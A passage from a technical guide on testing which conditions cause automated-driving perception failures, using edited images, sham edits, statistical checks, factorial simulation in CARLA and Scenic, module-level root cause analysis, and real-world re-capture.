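| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.924 | 0.867 | 0.858 | 0.958 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 0.916 | 0.817 | 0.858 | 0.840 |

When the judges rejected an image from imgaug, it was almost always because it looked artificial. By contrast, altered scene content was the only reason for 67% of the rejections with Qwen and 74% with OpenAI's GPT-Image-1. In one of Qwen's fog images, the fog looked convincing, but a black car and a white van had disappeared.

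That kind of failure does the most harm in a detector test. The annotations still list the van, so the test counts a miss for a vehicle that is no longer in the picture. By the published counts, altered content was the only reason for rejection in about 3.5% of the judgements on Qwen's images and 10.5% of those on GPT-Image-1's. These rates apply to whole images, and an altered image may still contain all its pedestrians. But deleted objects could plausibly produce an effect of 3 percentage points, which the template above set as the smallest that matters.

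The acceptance rates are more useful for ranking editors than for showing that any one of them is good enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 44% of the edited images, while the other two judges accepted 72% and 76%. But it accepted 99% of the real photographs, so it may have detected artefacts that the others missed. Ruck and colleagues did not check the judgements against human ones or run a detector on the images.

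An edited image can look real to every judge and still be an invalid test. The weather may be the wrong strength. Ruck and colleagues suspect that image editors produce more extreme weather than the real photographs show, and an instruction such as "add heavy rain" does not specify a rate such as 10 mm per hour. The edit may also add things that usually accompany the condition, such as umbrellas, so that "rain" again covers several possible triggers.

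A daytime photo edited to look like night may lack the blur and noise of a real night photo. At night, a camera uses a longer exposure, which produces blur, and amplifies a weak signal, which produces noise. A simulator can change the light before the virtual camera records the scene, and real photographs of the same place by day and by night avoid the problem altogether.

The evidence on night edits is mixed. The judges liked them, but when Ruck and colleagues measured the distance between images with CLIP, the generative editors' night images were 65 to 110 times as far from real night photographs as real night photographs were from each other. The researchers attribute this to CLIP's sensitivity to overall brightness and colour. *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the team's own editing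 method did worse at night than an older one on a measure of distance from real images. The team suspects that diffusion models, which many current editors use, handle light and brightness badly. For now, edited night scenes are better for screening candidate conditions than for confirming one.

### Changing a coat or another single object

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. To edit a photograph, many methods first run this process backwards, a step called inversion, to find the noise that would produce the photograph. They then generate the picture again from the same noise with a changed description.

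*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023), an early method of testing image classifiers this way, automated the whole process. One model writes a caption for the image, a language model changes one aspect of the caption, and a diffusion model redraws the image to match. In one case, LANCE replaced the huskies pulling a dog sled with schnauzers, and the classifier no longer recognised the sled.

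Changing one word in a caption sometimes changed several things in the picture. When "woman" became "lifeguard", the diffusion model also altered the person's apparent gender and made them muscular. Changing "people" to "athletes" altered a person's apparent race. A drop in accuracy after the first edit could therefore come from the occupation, the gender or the build. An instruction to put a pedestrian in a dark winter coat may also add a hood, a scarf and an evening sky.

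Local edits are harder in crowded road scenes. Soroco, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) point out in *HorizonWeaver* that most image-editing models were trained on art or pictures of single objects, and that words alone rarely identify one car among many. Their model for driving scenes ties each instruction to the pixels inside the object's bounding box. It is trained to return the image unchanged when the instruction is blank, and to restore the original when an edit is reversed.

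An edit can spread into an object's surroundings even when the right object is selected. Yin and colleagues call this "edits leakage" and found that changing an object's colour often disturbed details next to it. Their method restricts the edit to a mask outlining the object and restores the original content outside the mask at every generation step.

Another approach is to cut out the object, edit the cut-out and blend it back into the photograph. Soroco and colleagues produced some of their training data this way, using Poisson blending, which hides the seam by adjusting the inserted patch to its surroundings. This can shift the colours of the whole patch, so in a test of dark clothing the engineer should measure the coat's brightness after blending.

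An engineer may not need a generative editor to change clothing colour. For example, multiplying the brightness of every pixel in the coat by 0.3 darkens it and leaves the folds, outline and background unchanged. The result may look slightly flat, but the engineer knows exactly what changed and can repeat the test at 0.5 and 0.7 to see whether misses rise as the coat gets darker.

### Masking, cropping and inpainting

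When the suspected condition is the presence of something, the engineer can remove it from the image and see whether the error disappears. In the earlier example of black bears mistaken for sloth bears, the engineer would remove the zoo fence. Each removal method leaves its own artefacts, so each needs a different sham edit.

| Edit | Likely artefact | Suitable sham edit |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the object with a grey or blurred patch | Hard edges and flat areas unlike anything in the training images | The same patch over something irrelevant, equally close to the pedestrian |
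| Crop the image so that the object falls outside | The detector enlarges the crop to its usual input size, so the pedestrian covers more pixels | A crop of the same size that still includes the object |
| Inpaint the object, so that an editor fills the gap with background | A leftover shadow or reflection, or a new object in the gap | Inpainting of an equally large area of plain background |
| Move or shrink the pedestrian and inpaint the area left free | Cut-out edges, or a shadow in the wrong place | The pedestrian cut out and put back unchanged, with an equal area inpainted beside them |

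Yin and colleagues used the last method to test how segmentation models respond to an object's size and position. They inpainted only the area that the object no longer covered, softened the edges of that area, and used the new label map to keep the editor from drawing another object there. For size and position, they compared the edited images only with the originals, so it is unclear how much of the drop in performance comes from the inpainting.

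The same technique could test Li and colleagues' suggestion that detectors miss children because children look small. The engineer would shrink adults in the image to the height of a child at the same distance. If the detector then misses the shrunken adults as often as it misses children, size is probably enough to explain the gap in miss rates between children and adults.

A suspected condition can still be a cause of a miss even if removing it from the image changes nothing. In *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) edit the visual details that a model mentions when it explains an answer, then ask it the same question again. In their example, a model identifies a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen. Removing the headlights may not change the answer, because the other parts are enough. Likewise,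 if glare and a parked van can each cause a miss on their own, the miss will remain when only one is removed, so the engineer has to remove them separately and together.

### Sham edits

Inversion does not reproduce a photograph exactly. According to *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), a common form of inversion smooths the image and loses fine detail. A distant pedestrian may consist almost entirely of fine detail, so the editing process alone can make the model miss them. A sham edit, which puts the image through the same process without changing the suspected condition, measures how many misses the process causes.

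Prabhu and colleagues included such a control in 2023. They chose 15 categories from ImageNet, a standard image collection, that classifiers recognise by relying heavily on the background. For the control, they reconstructed the photographs with the same diffusion model and unchanged captions. The table shows the share of images that four classifiers labelled correctly.

| Classifier | Original | Reconstructed | Edited |
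|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.86% | 79.86% | 74.01% |
| ViT-B | 85.42% | 85.42% | 79.00% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.42% | 85.24% | 81.18% |
| CLIP | 56.25% | 55.90% | 48.27% |

Reconstruction had almost no effect, so it does not explain why ResNet-50 lost 5.85 percentage points on the edited images. But reconstruction cannot reveal mistakes that occur only when the editor has something to change. When 15 people checked 50 edited images, the original label was no longer plausible in about 5% of cases. One edit turned a typewriter labeled "space bar" into a stapler. If ResNet-50 had been right on four-fifths of such images before the edit, wrong labels could account for up to 4 of the 5.85 points. This estimate is rough, but it shows that edits can be invalid even when reconstruction has almost no effect.

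Yin and colleagues ran the same kind of control on 13 segmentation models. The table shows the models' average overlap scores (IoU) on images from Pascal VOC, a public collection of everyday photographs.

| Images | Average overlap score |
|---|---|
| Original | 84.43% |
| Reconstructed | 83.19% |
| New colour | 80.47% |
| New weather | 79.64% |
| New material | 60.04% |

The paper describes the effect of reconstruction, 1.24 points, as negligible. That is fair for material, where reconstruction accounts for 5% of the total loss, but for colour it accounts for 31%. An engineer who compared the recoloured images with the originals would therefore overstate the effect of colour by almost half.

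A better sham edit has the editor make a similar change in the same place. To test dark clothing, the engineer can repaint the pale coat a different pale colour. This reproduces the leakage around the coat and the loss of fabric texture, which a plain reconstruction may not do.

### Checking each edit

Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, use three tests that apply to almost any editor. For composition, the editor should return the original image when instructed to change nothing. For reversibility, adding the condition and then removing it should restore the original image. For effectiveness, a separate model must recognise the attribute's new value in the edited image. An engineer testing dark clothing can check effectiveness by measuring the coat's brightness and comparing it with the boundary in the claim.

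These tests do not show where an edit changed the image. Ding and colleagues check this automatically. A detector and a segmentation model outline the object that the edit should affect, and the software widens the outline slightly. It then aligns the original and edited images and marks every pixel whose colour or local structure differs clearly between them. An edit passes if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline and fewer than 30% of those outside have changed. They retried each failed edit once, after which about a fifth passed, and excluded the rest.

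Two people also judged the validity of 128 edits. The automatic check agreed with one of them on 115 edits and with the other on 122, while the two people agreed with each other on 111. The check therefore agreed with each person about as often as they agreed with each other, at least for the edits in that study, which included changing a red traffic light to green.

The 30% limit is too high for a small pedestrian. In a 1280 × 720 image, a person 50 pixels wide and 150 tall covers at most 7,500 pixels. The check would allow changes to about 274,000 pixels elsewhere, more than 36 times the person's area. For clothing edits, the limit should be close to zero, especially around the pedestrian, where changing the background would alter the contrast.

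Fog and night change the whole image, so this check does not work for them. The engineer can instead check whether each annotated object is still there. The fog formula helps by predicting how much contrast an object should keep. If a car 20 metres away has vanished in fog that should leave it 55% of its contrast, the editor has deleted it.

Using a perception model's errors to check edited images is risky. Yin and colleagues run a separate segmentation model on the edited image and drop any pixel where that model's error is more than twice, or less than half, the average for the pixel's class. This removes faulty areas, but it can also remove real effects, because different models often fail on the same things. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that valid edits can cause large errors too, and chose the factor of two to avoid filtering too much. In a test of a triggering condition, it is safer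 to judge edits only by their content. People who do not know the detector's results can check a random sample, noting whether the condition changed as intended, whether the pedestrian is still in the annotated place and whether anything else changed.

### Counting the pairs

In an invented example, an engineer takes 400 photographs of pedestrians in pale coats, each from a different drive. One edit makes the coat dark, and the sham edit gives it another pale colour. All the edits pass the checks.

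| Version | Newly missed | Newly found | Total missed | Change in miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 40 (10%) | – |
| Sham edit | 18 | 12 | 46 (11.5%) | +1.5 points |
| Dark coat | 46 | 14 | 72 (18%) | +8 points |

The dark coats raise the miss rate by (46 − 14) / 400 = 8 points, and the sham edit raises it by (18 − 12) / 400 = 1.5 points, so the net effect of dark clothing is 6.5 points. Editing only the failures would be misleading, because the sham edit made 12 of the 40 original misses disappear. An engineer who looked only at those 40 would conclude that a meaningless change had a 30% success rate.

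McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain such a difference. It ignores pairs with the same result in both versions and compares the numbers of changes in the two directions, b and c:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If neither direction is more likely than the other, the result exceeds 3.84 in only about 5% of experiments. Comparing the original with the dark coat gives (46 − 14)² / (46 + 14) = 17.1, which would be very unlikely by chance. Comparing the original with the sham edit gives (18 − 12)² / (18 + 12) = 1.2, which could easily occur by chance.

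The engineer still has to test the net effect of 6.5 points by comparing the dark-coat version of each photograph directly with its sham edit. The detector misses 26 more people in the dark-coat versions, so b − c = 26, but b + c depends on how often the two edits change the detector's result on the same photographs. If these changes overlap as much as possible, the two versions give different results for 30 photographs, and χ² is 26² / 30 = 22.5. If they never overlap, the two versions give different results for 90 photographs, and χ² is 7.5. The net effect is statistically significant in either case.

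The overlap still affects how precisely we can estimate the size of the effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from 3.9 to 9.1 points with the greatest overlap and from 1.9 to 11.1 points with none. Only the first interval lies entirely above the 3-point limit in the template. The engineer can count the overlap exactly from the results for each photograph.

McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs are independent. If many photographs come from the same drives, the engineer can calculate the difference in misses for each drive, then randomly swap the labels "dark coat" and "sham edit" for whole drives. Repeating this thousands of times shows how often chance alone produces a difference of 26 misses.

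### Why images alone do not determine the right edit

All these checks compare an edited image with some idea of how it should look. Pan and Bareinboim (2024) proved in *Counterfactual Image Editing* that photographs and their labels almost never determine how an edited image should look. Adding the correct causal graph of the labelled attributes is not enough either.

For example, suppose that half of the people in dry photographs stoop, and so do half of those in rainy ones. Rain might have no effect on posture, or it might make every upright person stoop and every stooping person stand up. The second possibility is absurd, but both would produce the same collection of photographs. They differ on whether an upright person in a dry photograph would stoop in the rain, and more photographs of the same kind would not show which is true.

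The ambiguity matters less for a safety analysis than for claims about one event, such as the claim that a detector would have found a particular pedestrian in dry weather. Half of the people would stoop in the rain in either case, so the average miss rate in rain would be the same. The numbers of newly missed and newly found pedestrians could differ, but with the same net effect.

Pan and Bareinboim's method lets the user name the features that an edit must treat correctly. In their example, the edit makes a woman's face look older. If most older people in the training data are men, an ordinary editor may also turn her into a man. Her gender should stay the same, but her hair may have to turn grey, because age affects hair colour.

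Other causal editing methods add assumptions that leave only one possible answer. Rasal and colleagues assume that the unrecorded influences on different attributes are independent of each other, and that each step from causes to effects is reversible. Their method can then infer a photograph's unrecorded influences, change one attribute, and regenerate the picture with those influences held fixed. The independence assumption is doubtful in street scenes. For example, the season affects both clothing and daylight, so it must be recorded.

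*Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) summarises which assumptions are enough. Without hidden confounders, the effect must always rise or always fall with the unrecorded influence. In the posture example, people who stoop more than others in dry weather must also do so in the rain, which rules out the absurd possibility. With hidden confounders, the method needs either a set of recorded attributes that satisfies the back-door criterion or an instrument, a variable that affects the result only through the condition.

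*Causal-Adapter* (2026), a method that adds causal control to an existing image generator, assumes that the user already knows the causal graph. It carries each change through to the attributes that depend on it, so making a face older can also affect its beard and hairline. When an engineer adds rain to an image, the graph therefore determines what else changes. If it has an arrow from rain to umbrellas, the edit also adds umbrellas, and the measured effect of rain includes the misses they cause. The effect may be smaller without that arrow, because the pedestrians are then shown in the rain without umbrellas.

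## Changing one factor at a time in simulation

In a simulator, the engineer changes the scene before the virtual camera records it, rather than editing a finished image. A darker coat therefore also casts the right shadow and reflects the right amount of lamplight, provided the simulator models both. Nothing else in the scene has to change, so this comes close to a literal do(X = x). The drawback is that the detector is responding to computer graphics rather than real camera images.

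### Replaying the same scene

Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, recorded clear-weather drives in CARLA, logged the position of every vehicle and pedestrian, and replayed the same positions in rain, in fog and at night. They wanted matched images for training, but the same method produces counterfactual pairs for a test, which nobody could record on a real road because the traffic would not repeat exactly.

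Saving the positions is safer than relying on a random seed, the number from which a simulator generates its random choices. The same seed normally gives the same traffic and pedestrians, but if a changed setting makes the program use one extra random number, every later choice may change as well.

Replaying positions also keeps the car on its recorded path. If the detector's output controls the car, a missed pedestrian delays the braking, and the next image shows the pedestrian from closer up. After a second or two, the runs being compared no longer show the same scene. The engineer should therefore fix the car's path when testing what causes a miss, but let the car react to the detector's output when testing whether the miss is dangerous.

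### From the real slice to a simulated test

1. Rebuild a sample of real scenes from inside and outside the slice, including scenes in which the detector succeeded. Copy the distances, obstacles and lamps, and the camera's height, lens and resolution.
2. Run the unchanged detector and compare its miss rates with the real ones.
3. Run the same scenes again without changes, to see how often the results differ anyway.
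4. Set the candidate condition to its reference value in the scenes from the slice, and add the condition to the scenes from outside.
5. Restore the original scenes and change each rival factor on its own.
6. Change pairs of factors together.
7. Repeat the test with new streets and new pedestrians.

If the weakness does not appear in step 2, the simulation probably lacks whatever causes it, such as dirt on the lens, and the later steps cannot test the claim.

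A failure in a simulated scenario isn't enough to tell us which factor triggered it. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, use language models to invent difficult layouts for a simulated robot that has to visit numbered tiles in a room. They count a whole scenario as a triggering condition if the robot violates a safety requirement in it. In one of the worst scenarios, obstacles crowd the starting point and the tiles are numbered from 1 to 20. The robot ran out of time or visited a wrong tile in 22 of 50 runs.

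The trigger may be the crowding, the long task, or the two together. ISO 21448 requires a specific condition of a scenario, so the engineer would still have to remove the obstacles, then put them back and shorten the task.

### Two factors at once

In an invented example, an engineer renders 400 scenes in four versions each, with a dark or pale coat against a dark hedge or a pale wall.

| Share of pedestrians missed | Pale wall | Dark hedge |
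|---|---|---|
| Pale coat | 5% | 7% |
| Dark coat | 6% | 20% |

Suppose the engineer changes one factor at a time, starting from the pale coat and the pale wall. The dark coat adds 1 percentage point and the hedge adds 2. Both effects are below 3 points, the smallest effect that matters according to the template above, so the engineer would dismiss them.

Starting from the dark coat and the hedge gives the opposite impression, that each factor explains nearly all of the 15-point rise. Lightening the coat removes 13 points, and replacing the hedge removes 14.

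A factorial design tests every combination and avoids both mistakes. The interaction is the effect of the coat against the hedge minus its effect against the wall:

(20% − 7%) − (6% − 5%) = 12 percentage points

The candidate condition is therefore a dark coat against a dark background. The coat's effect averages 7 points across both backgrounds, but that average is a poor estimate of its effect against either one.

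In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) found an interaction like this when they tested an image classifier on a rendered orange. The classifier was generally very accurate when they doubled the orange's size, but failed at that size in front of one sunlit mountain landscape. Testing size and background separately would have missed this failure.

Changing two factors only together doesn't show which one caused a change in performance. *Scenic* (Fremont, Dreossi and colleagues, 2018) tested a car detector on simulated scenes at noon in sunshine and at midnight in rain. Its precision, the share of its detections that were real cars, was 85.7% in the first set and 72.8% in the second. The drop could come from the darkness, the rain or their combination. Testing two more sets, one at noon in rain and one at midnight without rain, would have separated these effects.

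The number of combinations doubles with each two-valued factor, so five factors need 32 versions of every scene and ten need 1,024. Rendering 32 versions of 400 scenes makes 12,800 images, which is usually feasible. If it is not, a well-chosen half of the 32 versions is enough to estimate the effect of each factor and the interaction between each pair, as long as interactions among three or more factors are negligible.

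### One car detected as three

Scenic is a programming language for describing traffic scenes in which some features are fixed and others random. Fremont and colleagues used it to investigate a single failure of SqueezeDet, a small object detector they had trained on 4,000 images from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. In one test image, the detector reported three cars where there was only one, seen from behind at a slight angle. The researchers kept most of the scene fixed, let selected features vary, and generated 150 images for each variant.

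| What varied | Precision |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the original image) | 33.3% |
| Car model and colour | 80.3% |
| Background | 50.5% |
| Background, car model and colour | 61.3% |
| Position, heading and colour, by small amounts | 62.8% |
| Position, with the car staying close | 53.1% |
| Car model, with the car staying close | 58.6% |
| Position, with the same apparent angle | 58.9% |
| Position and angle | 67.5% |

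Fremont and colleagues concluded that the car's model, its closeness to the camera and the viewing angle all contributed. The first four rows, which form a two-by-two design, make the role of the model and colour less clear. Varying the model and colour raised precision by 47 points when the background was fixed, but by only 10.8 points when the background varied too.

A likely reason is that the researchers started from a failure, so almost any change would help, as with edits of photographs. Small shifts in position, heading and colour raised precision to 62.8%, which is a fairer baseline than 33.3%. Only two variants exceed it. The one with new car models and colours is clearly higher, and the one with any position and angle is slightly higher.

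As a further check, Fremont and colleagues replaced a tenth of the training images with pictures of close cars. Precision on general scenes rose from 82.9% to 87.4%, while the share of cars found fell from 92.7% to 91.6%. Replacing the same number of images with cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the failed image lowered precision to 78.7%. The training data was evidently weak on close cars.

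### A cyclist behind parked cars

Neurohr used the CARLA simulator to estimate the effect of three potential triggering conditions on a whole vehicle. In the simulated scenario, a car drives straight through a three-armed junction while a cyclist turns left without giving way. The car has a front camera and YOLOv4, a common object detector. Neurohr drew 900 random combinations of starting positions, speeds, weather and up to seven parked cars. The outcome was the required acceleration, roughly how hard the car must brake to avoid a collision.

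| Comparison | Average causal effect | Relative causal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Parked cars block the view, or do not | 2.01 m/s² | 1.82 |
| Low or high light | 0.85 m/s² | 1.28 |
| Low or medium light | 0.41 m/s² | 1.14 |
| Medium or high light | 0.44 m/s² | 1.13 |
| High or low precipitation | −0.03 m/s² | 0.99 |

Drawing the values at random removes confounding between them, since heavy rain is as likely with seven parked cars as with none. But whether the parked cars block the view also depends on where the car and the cyclist start, and those starting positions can affect the braking in other ways. Neurohr therefore used a causal graph to estimate the effects instead of comparing raw averages.

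Neurohr attributes the near-zero result for precipitation to CARLA, which he says does not implement precipitation, so the result does not show that rain is harmless. Shapiro and colleagues did render rain with CARLA, so the simulator may be missing rain's physical effects, such as water on the lens or longer braking distances. The result is still useful as an accidental sham test, because a setting that did nothing produced a difference of only 0.03 m/s². The 0.85 m/s² effect of light is therefore probably more than random variation. One such value gives only a rough idea of that variation, and Neurohr reports no confidence intervals.

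The parked cars hide the cyclist from any camera, so even a car with a perfect detector would have to brake late and hard. Their large effect is therefore also weak evidence about the detector. To measure the detector's share of the effect, the engineer can replace its output with the true positions of all visible objects and repeat the runs. Any effect that remains comes from the blocked view.

### Which module carries the failure

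Replacing a module's output in this way intervenes on the software instead of the scene. A condition in the scene starts a failure, but one or more modules have to carry it through to the final list of objects, and this replacement can help identify them.

In *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues search for the modules that cause failures in Autoware, an open-source driving system. Its largest configuration has ten modules. A neural network and a clustering program both find objects in LiDAR data, a third detector processes camera images, and the rest filter, merge and track the results. To test a suspected module, the researchers replace its output with the correct objects from the simulator, rerun the scene, and check whether the final failure disappears.

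Testing every combination of ten modules would take 1,024 runs, so the search discards whole branches. Where two branches merge, it corrects the branch with fewer modules leading to the merge. If the merged result becomes correct, that branch contains a cause, and the search sets the other aside. If the result stays wrong, the search drops the corrected branch. It then divides each remaining chain of modules in half and corrects one half at a time.

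Wang and colleagues tested the method on seven groups of real, developer-reported faults, all involving missed obstacles. It averaged an F1 score of 95.4%, compared with 75.0% for the best of three earlier methods. F1 combines the share of flagged modules that were at fault with the share of faulty modules found. The search took about three interventions and less than five minutes per failure. On faults they injected into the software themselves, the method scored 96.7% for single faults and 88.6% for multiple faults.

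Many failures had several correct answers, because repairing any one of several paths would have been enough. The score of 95.4% is generous because it uses whichever answer fits best. In the largest configuration, the score fell from 97.5% to 78.3% when the method had to name the modules on all the paths. The method is therefore better at finding a repair that works than at listing everything that is wrong.

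Two failures on a real test car gave similar results. In the first, the car missed a pedestrian standing close to a stationary car 13 metres ahead, and correcting the clustering program's output was enough to make the pedestrian appear. The second involved a traffic cone 10 metres ahead, for which the researchers corrected both the LiDAR network and the module that validates its detections. In Apollo, another driving system, correcting the camera detector alone did not restore a missed pedestrian, because the fusion module also discarded the pedestrian.

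This identifies the clustering program as the module that lost the first pedestrian, but it does not test whether standing close to a car was the trigger. To test that, the engineer would have to move the pedestrian away from the car in small steps and record which module, if any, loses them at each distance. If the clustering program fails only when the gap is below half a metre, the engineer knows which module fails and can define the condition by that distance.

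The failure may also come from outside the perception system. In one simulated case, a car stopped in front of an uphill ramp as if the ramp were an obstacle. Wang and colleagues found that the object detectors had not caused the stop. The planning software was also reading unfiltered LiDAR points, which included points from the ramp.

### Failures caused by the rendering

The main objection to simulation is that a detector trained on photographs may miss a simulated pedestrian because the picture looks artificial. If the rendering causes as many misses with the condition as without it, subtracting one miss rate from the other cancels them out. The comparison is biased when the rendering causes more misses in one version than in the other. For example, if simulated black cloth reflects less light than real black cloth, the measured effect of dark clothing will be too large.

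One way to avoid the problem is to train the detector on simulated images, as in Scenic and the CARLA pedestrian-model experiment above. But the result then applies to a different model from the one in the car.

Leclerc and colleagues tested the objection. Their tool, built on the graphics program Blender, places 3D models in rendered scenes and varies the pose, size, background and texture. They used it on ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. When they gave objects such as a teapot or a hammer the skin of a zebra, crocodile or other animal, accuracy fell by 90 to 95% on images the classifier had got right before the change.

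In another experiment, they investigated why the classifier often failed on a coffee mug when its inside was visible. They suspected that the classifier relied on seeing coffee, so they filled the same mug with different mixtures of coffee, milk and water. The classifier gave the same answer for every mixture from only 20.7% of viewpoints. It was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug contained coffee, and other mixtures shifted its answers towards labels such as "bucket" and "pill bottle".

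To see whether such weaknesses exist outside the simulator, Leclerc and colleagues built a 3D model of a real studio and rendered household objects in it. For each object, they selected five renderings the classifier got right and five it got wrong. They recreated and photographed all ten arrangements in the studio, using a phone app to align the real object with the rendering. In 85% of cases, the classifier was either right on both the photograph and the rendering or wrong on both.

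Since half of the renderings were failures, guessing would have produced 50% agreement. The result is good evidence that simulated weaknesses are often real, but a fair number could still be false. If every disagreement involved a simulated failure, 30% of the simulated failures would not have occurred in the studio. Agreement was also lower for metallic objects such as the hammer and the drill, whose reflections are hard to model, as are those of cars and wet roads.

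The 85% figure does not apply to a pedestrian detector. If a detector misses 6% of pedestrians, someone who always predicts a detection will be right 94% of the time, so the engineer has to report agreement on the failures separately. The studio test also compared single images and did not measure the effect of changing a condition. A closer check would recreate both versions of each pair.

### Checking the simulation against known results

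Before testing an unknown effect, the engineer can check whether the simulation reproduces the slice. Suppose the real detector misses 21% of pedestrians inside the slice and 6% outside. The rebuilt scenes might give any of these results:

| Missed inside the slice | Missed outside | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | 7% | The simulation reproduces the weakness |
| 34% | 31% | The rendering causes many misses of its own |
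| 6% | 6% | The simulation lacks the cause |

Leclerc and colleagues' figures show why this check is necessary. The classifier recognised the simulated mug 13.4% of the time and the simulated bowl 17.5% of the time when each was in an easy pose on a plain white background. It recognised mugs in 42% of ImageNet photographs of them, and bowls in 84%. The particular simulated mug and bowl may have been unusual, but experiments with them still start from a baseline accuracy unlike that on real photographs.

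The simulation should also reproduce effects whose direction is already known. Misses should increase with distance and occlusion, and fog should affect distant pedestrians most. Neurohr's simulation gave plausible directions for light and occlusion but not for rain, so it is unsuitable for testing claims about rain. These checks are necessary but not sufficient, because a simulator can model fog well and cloth badly.

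More realistic images do not necessarily solve the problem. Shapiro and colleagues passed CARLA's images through a diffusion model, which improved the wet roads and added snow, a condition CARLA does not offer. But the diffusion model also introduced false details and drew cyclists badly, so they blended its output with the original rendering. They then trained a detector on images from several versions of their method and tested it on real road photographs. The version without diffusion gave the best average precision, 33.0%, against 32.2% and 32.3% for the two complete versions with it. Training on raw CARLA images gave 29.9%, compared with 32.5% for conventional image filters.

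### Scenes rebuilt from recorded drives

Newer tools start from a real drive, so the street and traffic don't have to come from a catalogue of 3D models. *DrivingGaussian++* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs a drive from its camera images and LiDAR data. It represents the scene as many small, coloured, semi-transparent blobs in space, and models moving objects separately from the background. The user can then change textures, add weather, or insert and remove objects without retraining the reconstruction. Because these changes are made in three dimensions, they appear consistently in every camera.

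*SceneCrafter* (Zhu, Zou and colleagues, 2025), a project led by the robotaxi company Waymo, uses a diffusion model to edit the images from eight cameras directly. Users can change the weather or time of day and add or remove objects. Eleven people compared the results with those of two other methods and preferred SceneCrafter's weather edits 85.5% of the time. The comparison measured how faithful the edits look, but not whether a detector responds to them as it would to real weather.

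Both approaches make it easier to rebuild a slice and allow a simple baseline test. The engineer renders the reconstructed drive without edits and compares the detector's results with those on the original recording. The unedited render works like a sham edit, so the engineer should use its miss rate as the baseline when measuring a condition's effect.

SceneCrafter represents time of day by the angle of the sun, which an engineer can vary in steps, but it represents weather only by the words "sunny", "rainy", "foggy" and "snowy". It reduces all images to 512 × 512 pixels, which probably removes detail from distant pedestrians. To keep the scene's layout, it uses object boxes from the car's own detector. A pedestrian the detector missed has no box, so for an error slice the engineer should supply hand-drawn boxes.

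Sensors also record more than the weather in the scene. An edit that adds falling rain mainly tests the claim about reduced contrast, one of the three claims about rain discussed earlier. Drops on the lens and reflections from the road need their own models, as do glare and the noise and blur of a night exposure. If a tool changes only the camera images, the LiDAR data still match the original weather, and a system that combines the two sensors receives inputs that could not occur together.

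### Injecting errors without rendering

Some tests require so many simulated drives that rendering every image is too slow. *A Causal Probabilistic Framework for Perception-Informed Closed-Loop Simulation of Autonomous Driving* (Fei, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that passes the driving software a list of surrounding objects instead of images. A Bayesian network, a causal graph with probabilities, alters the list to imitate camera errors. The network can remove an object, change its size or position, or merge two vehicles into one.

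The network calculates, for example, how much contrast remains after fog, distance and drops on the lens have reduced it, and how much noise the camera adds in the dark. If the ratio of contrast to noise is below 3, the network treats the image as insufficient for detection. If the ratio is above 6, the network normally treats the image as sufficient.

Fei and colleagues tested a driver-assistance function in three situations. When the car approached a stationary vehicle in the dark, the vehicle repeatedly vanished from the object list, but the car braked almost as it did with perfect sensing. When the car followed a moving vehicle in fog and rain, its speed was also close to that with perfect sensing, but its acceleration became unsteady. When a vehicle ahead changed lanes and the network merged it with the next vehicle, the merged object appeared too close and the car braked unnecessarily.

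These runs show how a vehicle reacts if the camera makes such errors, but not that fog or darkness causes them, because Fei and colleagues built that link into the network from physics, engineering assumptions and rules of thumb. The framework would remove vehicles in dense fog even if the real detector handled fog perfectly. Glare, lens occlusion and calibration with real sensor data remain future work.

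The framework is therefore useful after the engineer has established a cause and measured its effect. The measured miss rates can then replace the assumed ones, but the timing of the misses also matters. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 20% of frames and each miss is independent, the probability of ten misses in a row is about one in ten million. But a detector that misses a pedestrian in a dark coat in one frame will often miss them in the next, perhaps during the whole approach. Driving software that can handle brief gaps in detection may not handle such long ones, so the engineer should inject whole sequences of misses from the earlier tests instead of sampling each frame independently.

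## Repeating the scene in the real world with one factor changed

In a controlled re-capture, the engineer records a real scene with the production camera, changes only the candidate condition, and records it again. This avoids the rendering errors of a simulator. To test dark clothing, for example, the engineer drives towards a dummy in a pale coat, then puts a dark coat of the same cut on it and drives the same line at the same speed. Each run takes several minutes, so most projects have time for only a few dozen, and the light, the weather and the car can all change between runs.

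The camera should sit behind the windscreen of the production car and use its normal exposure control, because noise, blur and reflections in the glass may contribute to the misses. Saving the raw images lets the engineer test later versions of the detector on the same runs.

| Place | What the engineer can hold fixed | What drifts or intrudes |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, with a print, a screen or an object | Light, camera settings, camera position | Artefacts of the print or screen |
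| Weather chamber | Fog density or rain setting, lamps, position of every object | Fog thins between refills, rain falls unevenly, surfaces stay wet |
| Revisited route | Road, buildings, signs | Traffic, pedestrians, season, sun angle, the car's exact position |
| Test track | Speed, path, the dummy's clothing and movement, lamps | Sun angle, cloud, temperature, dew, dirt on the windscreen |

The engineer can make a sham change here too, by taking the pale coat off the dummy, putting it back on and repeating the run. If the result changes, the handling of the dummy or the passage of time is affecting it.

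### Photographs under controlled light

In a laboratory, an engineer can separate low light from the camera's response to it. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) treats the lighting and the camera's settings as separate factors. For example, the engineer can keep the lamp constant and raise only the ISO, the sensor's sensitivity setting, to see whether noise alone causes misses.

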